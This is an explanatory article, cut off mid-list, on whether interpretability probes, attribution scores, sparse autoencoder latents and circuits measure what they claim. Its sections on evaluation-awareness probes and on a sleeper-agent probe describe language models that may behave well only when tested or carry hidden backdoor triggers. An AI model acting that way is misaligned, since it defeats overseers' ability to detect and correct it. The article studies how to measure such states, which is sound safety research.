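# Validity of interpretability measurements: whether probes and attribution scores measure what they claim

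## What probes and attribution scores measure, and what makes a measurement valid

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long vector of numbers for every position in the text. These vectors are the model's *activations*. People can learn almost nothing by looking at them directly, so researchers have built tools that reduce a network's workings to scores with readable names, such as how strongly the model's state signals "this statement is true", or how much a given word contributed to the model's answer.

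A score can be named after something it doesn't measure. A "truth score" might instead track how familiar a statement sounds, or whether it contains the word "not". In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the habit behind such errors "measurement by renaming". Their cases come from computational social science, where a researcher may compute the distance between two documents' vectors and report it as novelty, although the distance also grows when one document uses different jargon. Researchers can make the same mistake with scores computed from a model's internals.

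### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. To probe for whether a statement is true, for example, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each one through the model, and records the activation $h$ at a chosen layer, often at the last word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each label from $h$, keeping the model's weights fixed.

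Logistic regression solves it by searching for a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Difference of means needs no search at all. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

$$u=\bar h_{\text{true}}-\bar h_{\text{false}}.$$

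The score of a new statement is then the projection $u\cdot h$, which measures how far its activation lies along the line from the "false" centre to the "true" centre. Logistic regression is less constrained, since it can use any direction that separates the two classes. In both methods, only the labels connect the direction to truth.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses ten probes meant to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Four of them subtract the mean activation on deployment prompts from the mean on evaluation prompts. The other six, three mean differences and three trained linear classifiers, are built from labels that another language model assigned to written reasoning from eight benchmarks. These six can only learn what the labeling model responds to, so errors in how it identifies evaluation awareness carry over to the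 probes.

Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a high AUROC can still classify cases poorly at the threshold its user picks.

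A probe's result can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the property. In the best-known case, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The colour of the stones belonging to the player about to move switches every turn, and a linear probe cannot perform that switch. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the model kept no linear record of the board. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), who retell the case in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a location in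 it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score belongs to a piece of the input. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a film review and its output is $f(x)$. The simplest score for input feature $i$ is the gradient,

$$a_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. A word enters a language model as a vector, so the researcher computes one derivative per coordinate and condenses them into one number, for instance by taking the length of the gradient vector.

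Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words and $v(A)$ the model's output when only the words in $A$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\bigr].$$

The formula averages how much the output changes when word $i$ is added, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time. For example, a model might output 0 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and −0.6 for the review "not good". Adding "not" changes the output by −0.2 if it comes first and by −1.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.8. Adding "good" changes the output by 0.8 if it comes first and by −0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to −0.6, the full change from the empty text.

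In that example, the analyst has to replace the removed word with something, perhaps a blank or an average vector, because a model cannot process a text with a gap in it. The choice of replacement changes the scores.

Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and the output is already near its ceiling, a slight change to either word hardly moves the output, so both gradients are close to zero. The Shapley values still divide the credit between the two words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that attribution methods can disagree substantially on the same input. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods define "contribution" differently.

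### Sparse autoencoder latents and their descriptions

A probe needs somebody to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a network that researchers train to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes coefficients $z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h+b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder $D$ turns them back into an approximation of $h$. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues set out, training minimises the average of

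$$\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large coefficients and drives most of them to zero. Each entry of $z$, together with its dictionary direction, is called a *latent*. A dictionary usually has several times as many latents as $h$ has coordinates, and only a few are active at any one position in a text.

To describe latents in bulk, researchers collect the passages on which each latent fires most strongly and have a language model write a description, such as "deadlines in legal documents". An *automated interpretability score* measures how accurately a language model can use that description to predict where the latent will fire in fresh passages. A high score is good evidence that the description predicts firing on passages like those in the test. The score does not measure whether the rest of the network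 uses the latent.

### What makes a reading of a score valid

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before interpretability researchers did, because traits such as anxiety and creativity can't be measured directly. They distinguish a measurement's reliability from its validity. *Reliability* is how little a score changes when someone repeats the measurement with changes that should not affect it. For a probe, those changes might be a different random seed or different wording in the prompts used to fit it. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of its target for a stated use.

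The modern idea of validity comes largely from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which imagines a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Deciding between these interpretations requires testing further predictions. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with other signs of tension. If the scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, the ambition interpretation becomes less plausible.

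Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated his 1989 definition, which describes validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they base on them. On this view, it makes little sense to call a test valid without specifying the inference, because people can draw both sound and unsound inferences from the same scores.

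A "sleeper agent" is a backdoored model that behaves normally until a trigger in the input sets off harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a probe for such models, a difference-of-means direction, from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and "no" as the contrasting answers. The fitting data contained no triggers or harmful behaviour, but the resulting score still picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, as Barez and colleagues recount.

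Someone who wants a filter for this model's backdoor has strong evidence for reading the score as "this input triggers the bad behaviour". There is much less evidence for the more obvious reading, that the model registers it is doing something dangerous. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute their success to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, a direction fitted to an unrelated question might have worked too, and the word "dangerous" in the prompt explains little. Validity cannot be a property of the probe alone, because the same scores support one reading better than the other.

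Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagree. In *The concept of validity*, they hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence for it. The view has some appeal for neural networks, because an experimenter can change an internal state directly and see whether the score changes, but it leaves open how to establish that the state is, say, a belief.

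### Four claims from one probe result

Suppose a linear probe classifies held-out statements as true or false with 95% accuracy. People use results like this to support at least four different claims.

The weakest claim is that truth is *decodable*, meaning that a linear function of the activations recovers the label on data of this kind. The probe result directly supports this claim, which is modest because much can be decoded from text before a model processes it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran several published decoding analyses with static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context) in place of the model's activations. The comparison measures how much of the evidence for an inner representation is already present in relations between words. Decodability is enough for the sleeper-agent filter, as long as it holds on the inputs the filter will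 receive.

The claim that a model *represents* truth means that its activations carry truth itself, not just a correlate from which the probe can compute the answer. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is "computable from" the activations from one that is "encoded in" them. To show that truth is encoded, researchers need evidence that the probe isn't computing it, for which they use control tasks with random labels. They also need evidence that the score still tracks truth in data where the obvious correlates point the other way. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues' own definition of a feature also requires an effect on the model's behaviour, which is part of the next claim.

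The next claim is that the model *uses* what the probe found. A network can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still decode it. Only an intervention can show use. The experimenter changes the activation along the probe's direction and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the model may still be using a second copy of the information held elsewhere. If it does, the direction affects the output, but the effect may come from a correlated property that the direction also carries. An intervention therefore shows that the model uses *truth* only if there is also evidence that the direction represents truth.

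*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reexamines an experiment in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a vector for one of two competing entities into a model. The model's predictions about which of two conflicting beliefs would dominate shifted accordingly, and they took this as evidence that the model monitors its own states. But linear probes with access only to the entities' context-free word vectors predicted the same labels at least as well as the model did. The injection may have only disturbed an ordinary calculation about the words, so its effect on the predictions doesn't prove that the model monitors itself.

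The strongest claim is that the model *believes* the statements the probe scores as true. There is no agreed test for this, but on the functional account common in philosophy, a belief is a state that tends to track the facts, fits with the holder's other beliefs, and guides what the holder does across many situations. A belief probe should therefore give opposite scores to "Paris is in France" and its negation, keep working when the topic or phrasing changes, and find a state that shapes the model's answers on tasks other than judging sentences. It should also separate what the model takes to be true from what most people say or what the writer of the text evidently thinks. According to the literature review in *World Properties without World Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann, and separately Farquhar and colleagues, found that truth probes fail to generalise in basic ways. A probe with that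 fault does not support even the weaker claim that the model represents truth.

### Reliability caps validity and guarantees none

Repeating a measurement is usually the easiest check, but it does not replace the others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of interpretability methods against scientific standards. Probing gets a clear pass for reproducibility but only a "maybe" for both falsifiability and predictive power.

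Let a probe's score be

$$S=0.3\,T+0.9\,C+e,$$

where $T$ is the target, $C$ is a confound, and $e$ is noise that takes a fresh value at every measurement. $T$ and $C$ are independent, each with variance 1, and the noise is independent of both, with variance 0.10. The variance of the score is then $0.09+0.81+0.10=1$. A second measurement of the same cases repeats the first two terms exactly and draws new noise, so the two sets of scores share a variance of 0.90 and correlate at 0.90. Most people would call that a dependable instrument. Its correlation with the target is 0.3. With the confound it is 0.9.

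The general rule takes three lines. Write any score as $S=U+e$, where $U$ is the part that stays the same on repetition. If the noise is independent from one measurement to the next, the correlation between repeats, which is the reliability $\rho$, equals $\operatorname{Var}(U)/\operatorname{Var}(S)$. For any target $Y$ that is unrelated to the noise, only $U$ can contribute to the correlation, and so

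$$\operatorname{corr}(S,Y)=\sqrt{\rho}\;\operatorname{corr}(U,Y)\le\sqrt{\rho}.$$

*Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* gives this standard result of test theory in the same form. With a reliability of 0.90, a score cannot correlate with any target at more than $\sqrt{0.90}$, or about 0.95. Reliability sets no minimum correlation, because $\operatorname{corr}(U,Y)$ can be zero. Psychometricians call $U$ the "true score", which is misleading here because $U$ is only what remains after averaging away the noise. In this example $U$ is $0.3T+0.9C$, so averaging a thousand repeats would raise the correlation with the target only from 0.30 to about 0.32.

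Messick uses the term "excess reliable variance" for consistent variation in a measurement that comes from some attribute other than the one being measured. Repeated-measurement studies can expose noise but not this variance, because it recurs each time.

A reported AUROC can hide the fault completely. Let $T$ and $C$ each take the values +1 and −1 with equal chance, keep the same formula, and let the noise be normally distributed. The same score then has a different AUROC for the target depending on how $T$ and $C$ are related in the dataset. The AUROC is about 0.71 when they vary independently and 1.00 when they always agree, say because every true statement in the dataset is also a familiar one. When they always disagree, it falls to 0.004, which means the score ranks almost every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

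A researcher who suspects a particular confound can estimate how much it contributes to a measurement. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that plausibly draws on creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on creativity's share, and the upper bound is 84%.

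The same reasoning applies to the invented case. When target and confound are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the score add up to at most the reliability. If the reliability is 0.90 and the score's correlation with the confound is 0.9, its correlation with the target can be at most $\sqrt{0.90-0.81}=0.3$. A researcher can work this out without measuring the target, but has to think of the confound first.

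## What stability tests show

Stability tests measure a score's reliability. Between one measurement and the next, an experimenter can change:

- the random seed, which sets the instrument's starting weights
- the sample of data that goes into fitting or scoring the instrument
- the wording of the prompts
- the input itself, by an amount too small to alter its meaning
- the instrument as a whole, by training a fresh copy, perhaps with slightly different settings.

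Stability under one of these changes does not imply stability under another. A probe can give the same result on every new sample of test questions but a different result when someone rewords the prompt.

### One probe, thirty-six prompts

Several groups study whether language models recognize that they are being tested, since a model that does could behave well only during tests. They usually build a probe by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and its mean activations on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then score how well this direction separates new examples, compare scores across models, and check whether larger models score higher. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that this method does not specify how to word the prompts that announce an evaluation.

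Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, then crossed them to get 36 pairs. The task text inside the framings was byte-identical, so any difference between two directions had to come from the framing. Noël then tested how well each direction separated the same 400 items, some from testing and some from deployment. The score was the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, which is the usual measure in this field. It ranges from 0 to 0.5 and stays the same if the ranking is reversed.

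Most of the results come from four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family. The three framing pairs below use the same evaluation framing, in which an oversight team watches the session live, and differ only in the deployment framing. Each column gives the scores for one model size, in billions of parameters.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
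| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API serving an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would find that evaluation awareness grows with scale when using the agent framing but shrinks when using the private chat. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations are positive and 15 are negative, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had reported scaling relationships of opposite sign, and both of their correlations fall within this range.

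A correlation based on four points is unreliable, so the signs might be noise. Noël grants that noise would probably have produced both signs too. A better test is whether a given pair's slope repeats on new data. Noël split the 400 items in half 20 times and refitted every slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the standard correction for using only half the items. The slopes are therefore fairly repeatable across items, but they depend on the prompt.

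The directions are also much more stable across items than across framing pairs. Two directions from the same framing pair, built on separate halves of the items, have a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 a right angle. Even a direction built from a single item has a cosine of 0.9925 with its pair's direction. Two directions from different framing pairs have an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A test that only resampled items would therefore have shown almost perfect stability.

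### Why more test items barely help

To find out what the scores depend on, Noël used generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that involve arbitrary choices, such as who marks an essay. It divides the variance of the scores among the thing being measured, each of the choices, and their interactions. In Noël's main design, the model accounts for 0.8% of the variance.

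The theory also predicts how reliably a given design can compare models. If a researcher averages over $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of items, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G=\frac{V_M}{V_M+\dfrac{V_{MF}}{k}+\dfrac{V_{MI}}{n}+\dfrac{V_R}{kn}}.$$

Here $V_M$ is the variance between models after averaging over everything else. $V_{MF}$ measures how much the differences between models change from one framing pair to another, $V_{MI}$ measures how much they change from one item to another, and $V_R$ is the remaining variance. The formula leaves out any framing effect that raises every model's score by the same amount, because such an effect does not change the differences between models.

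With one framing pair and one sample of items, the coefficient is 0.018. By the square-root ceiling, such a score cannot correlate with any fixed property of the models at more than about 0.13. Adding items shrinks only the terms with $n$ underneath. As $n$ goes to infinity with $k=1$, the coefficient approaches

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M+V_{MF}}=0.021,$$

so $V_{MF}$ must be about 47 times $V_M$, and no quantity of test items reduces it. Adding framing pairs does. As $k$ grows, with the items kept as they are in the design, the coefficient approaches 0.541.

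That is still below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that meeting the standard would take about nine framing pairs, instead of the one used in current practice, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

The ranking of the models changes from prompt to prompt. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scores highest under 11 of the 36 pairs and the largest under 14.

A published score can depend on unreported details of the scoring procedure as well as on wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all compatible with the published description, that differed in details such as which tokens to average over and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. When Noël added the version as a factor, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, changing only the line endings reversed the sign of a headline result.

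### What the evaluation-awareness scores respond to

Noël also examined the 400 scoring items and found that a classifier using only word counts separates the testing items from the deployment items with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests, so words like "choice" and "write" are enough to tell them apart. Any direction that tracks prompt format will therefore score well on these items, even if it has nothing to do with evaluation.

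Noël tested how high a meaningless direction can score, using material Manek had released for one of the published probes. That probe's direction is an average of 204 paired differences. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random, which removes the direction's meaning but keeps the rest of the procedure. Across four models and two ways of rendering the prompts, these content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The published score was clearly above the content-free level for one model under the first rendering and for two other models under the second.

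One published result survived the correction that Noël could apply. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of +0.600 between score and size over 15 models. Picking the best of many layers inflates every score, so Noël subtracted the amount that layer selection alone would produce, and the correlation fell only to +0.561. Noël has not done the random-sign check, a harder test that requires running all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

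The pattern in the study is more reliable than the exact percentages. Four models leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ, and the largest has only 7 billion parameters. Noël repeated the design on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, up to 32 billion parameters, and the framings again produced both positive and negative correlations. But differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance on Qwen3 and 13.1% on OLMo-2, where 83% of the framing pairs gave a positive correlation. Noël also invented the framings, so their spread may differ from that of the prompts researchers actually write. These results are not evidence either way on whether models represent being evaluated, but even if models do, a single-prompt probe would be a poor way to compare them.

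### Small changes to the input

Researchers have been testing the stability of attribution scores for longer, mostly by adding small amounts of noise to an image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8 units. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, of integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a reference image) and of DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a reference image back through the layers). Deliberately chosen changes altered the scores more. After one such change, the network still classified an image as a trailer truck, but the attribution map highlighted a cloud above the truck instead.

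Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to images of handwritten digits in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). The noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities but changed the explanations considerably, especially those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map correctly gives the output's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the noise. The map changes because the network's sensitivity has changed, so they reject the conclusion that the attribution methods are broken.

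An invented model with a single input makes the point:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The output of $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y=x$, but its slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which equals 11 at $x=0$ and −9 at $x\approx0.00314$. A correct gradient score must therefore change from 11 to −9 while the output rises by about 0.003. A rule that assigns a score of 3 to every input of every model would pass any stability test because its scores never change, but they would provide no information about the model.

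For a model with many inputs, a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. The model's curvature therefore dictates how unstable a correct gradient map must be. Ghorbani and colleagues also show why images are so vulnerable. If the output is $g(w\cdot x)$ for some nonlinear $g$, the gradient changes by the fraction

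$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

Suppose an attacker shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If $\delta$ is the vector of these shifts, then $w\cdot\delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When a weight vector of fixed length is spread over more inputs, that sum grows, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the map.

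Later work has quantified the problem with using stability as the only criterion. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a reliability score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between explanations before and after a harmless change. A constant explanation gets the maximum score of 1, but in a test of practical usefulness it explained none of the variance in the outcome. Gradient-times-input scores explained 87%, but their stability from one time step to the next was only 0.21. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Their comparison suggests that stability over time is not necessary either, since the most useful method was also the least stable.

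A constant map fails quickly if the test also asks whether the attribution predicts the model's behaviour. Yeh and colleagues introduced such a pair of measures in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a set radius. Infidelity, in the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is

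$$\mathbb{E}_I\!\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\right].$$

To measure infidelity, the experimenter draws a random perturbation $I$, uses the attribution $\phi$ to predict how much the output will change, and squares the error. A constant map, which gives every input the same attribution, has zero max-sensitivity but usually has high infidelity.

Some instability is avoidable. In the invented example, averaging the slope over one full wiggle gives a score of 1. For a step of 0.5 in $x$, a score of 1 predicts a change of 0.5, which is within 0.02 of the true change, while a score of 11 predicts 5.5. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that smoothing an attribution lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. They also show that an explanation much more sensitive than the model itself must fit the model badly at some nearby input.

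The noise experiments suggest that a gradient map is poor evidence for a claim like "these pixels are the reason the network classified the image as a truck." Such a reason should survive a change to the image that is too small to affect the classification. The map is still an accurate record of the slope of the network's output at one input.

### SAE latents across training runs

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of new latents in no particular order, so researchers must pair up the latents before comparing two runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents and saw the same data in the same order; only the seed differed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners. They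 counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

By that standard, 42% of the latents were shared. The share was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. In a typical one of nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

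A latent without a counterpart can still look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would fire. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Someone using only one of the two SAEs would have had no sign that anything was missing.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but that it should not be taken as the list of features the model "truly" uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the field to make consistency across runs a standard requirement. If latents change with the seed, they argue, other researchers cannot replicate the circuits built from them and must describe the latents again after every run. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it through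 a latent also depend on the latent being a definite thing. Some critics say that a good-enough decomposition is sufficient for exploration, to which they reply that a safety claim needs a measured level of stability.

Their measure is the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching $M$ between dictionaries with directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_M\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|}.$$

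On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues reached an average cosine of 0.80 between latents and their partners with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents at each position. This is not directly comparable to the 42%, which is the share of latents above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, worked at a different place in the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most common group.

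The studies disagree on which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK highest, but Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than the older design that penalises large coefficients. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the same. In its comparison at similar sparsity, 9.8% of TopK latents almost never recurred, against 0.3% for the older design. However, the older design reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance against 89% for TopK.

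Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent recurs across runs. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off near 8%.

The unstable latents mostly respond to surface features such as fragments of words or punctuation. Deleting them harmed the reconstruction far less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Together, though, they cover much the same region of activation space in every run. This could happen if each run describes that region with different directions, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. To check that this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data with known features, some of them confined to a plane. Latents for the features in the plane recurred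 only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other features almost always recurred.

Researchers can also test stability by rewording the input. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase. As they scaled up TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the rate fell from 65% to 58.5% for rare latents and from 99.8% to 95.6% for common ones. They traced the loss to $k$, the number of latents the SAE keeps. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cut the rate for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, whereas changing the dictionary size made little difference. A rare latent's activation is often barely large enough to rank in the top $k$, so a slight shift can take it out.

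A larger $k$ improves reconstruction, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, but Paulo and Belrose found that it lowers agreement between seeds, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Tuning $k$ for reconstruction alone may therefore reduce stability under both tests.

### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit is a subset of a model's internal connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To find one, researchers pair a normal input ("the book") with a corrupted one ("the books"). They replace the value on a single connection with the one from the corrupted input and measure how much the output changes. They average this effect over many pairs and keep the connections with the largest averages.

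Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it varies. The variation begins with the effects of individual connections. On GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs is often close to half the mean effect. Most researchers use a gradient approximation because computing exact effects is slow. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean.

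Selecting the top connections amplifies these fluctuations. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and found a circuit each time. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of connections the two share by the number that appear in either. This overlap averaged 0.561, compared with 0.799 when they reworded the prompts instead.

Changes to the method could reduce stability more. In one case on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how the procedure averages scores and replaces connections. The two resulting circuits for a task about comparing years had an overlap of only 0.086. Both circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 0.20 and 0.19, so the error rate was no basis for choosing between them. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit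 stable.

Part of this variation comes from the method and part from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that a better way of adding up gradients makes circuits from different samples at least as similar as before, and often more so. They also found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt on GPT-2 small. These circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with almost no connections in common between the groups. The model seems to use different circuits for the same task depending on the sentence pattern.

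That is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for reworded prompts. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which could blend several circuits into one stable average. They also did not reword the subject–verb prompts. If Wu and colleagues are right, better estimation cannot remove the differences between templates because the circuits themselves differ, just as a correct gradient map changes when the slope does.

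*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for certifying that a circuit will stay the same under bounded changes to the dataset. The certificate doesn't cover changes outside that bound, so a new template could still lead to a different circuit.

### Unstable but right, stable but wrong

If a score changes with something that should not matter, that refutes any claim that assumes the score is independent of it. Noël's results show that one prompt is not enough to rank models by evaluation awareness. The seed experiments show that a single SAE run does not find the definitive set of a model's features, but they don't show whether the latents it does find are real.

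Song and colleagues give an example in which SAEs recovered nearly all the true features even though training runs disagreed with one another. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known features. The learned dictionaries matched the true features at an average cosine of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77. Because there were twice as many latents as features, each run could select a different set of good matches. A researcher who saw only the 0.77 might have dismissed a dictionary that contained nearly all the true features.

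Instability also does not show that the question has no unique answer, and Méloux and colleagues are careful not to claim that it does. An explanation is non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, however much data there is. We would expect unstable circuits in that case, but small samples and rough approximations also produce them.

Stability is some evidence that a measurement is valid. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the agreement between seeds disappeared, while descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Agreement between seeds therefore reflected a difference between trained and random weights that the description scores missed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, since some findings ought to hold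 across every sound method. This is plausible when errors are random, but it fails when every repetition shares the same confound. For example, a researcher might average over a hundred framings but then score every direction on items that word counts can separate.

In a reanalysis of seven models, Noël subtracted the average score of arbitrary directions from each model's score and divided by the spread of those directions' scores. The generalizability coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484, but two of the four Qwen2.5 models now had negative averages, meaning that their evaluation-awareness directions did worse than arbitrary ones. The higher coefficient shows that the models differed consistently in how far their directions beat or fell short of arbitrary ones, which is not a measure of evaluation awareness.

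## Probe accuracy and the baselines it must beat

Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of words in new sentences with 97% accuracy, and retraining it gives similar accuracy each time. The model's activations may encode parts of speech. But the probe may instead have learned to map words to their parts of speech, using the activations only to identify each word. Or the labels may be so easy to predict from the text that a word count would do as well without the model.

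Held-out accuracy does not distinguish between these explanations. It shows that the probe has not just memorised whole sentences, but a probe that has memorised individual words can still do well, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and a standard English corpus in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their procedure has four steps:

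1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "house" draws "past-tense verb", it counts as a past-tense verb in every sentence.
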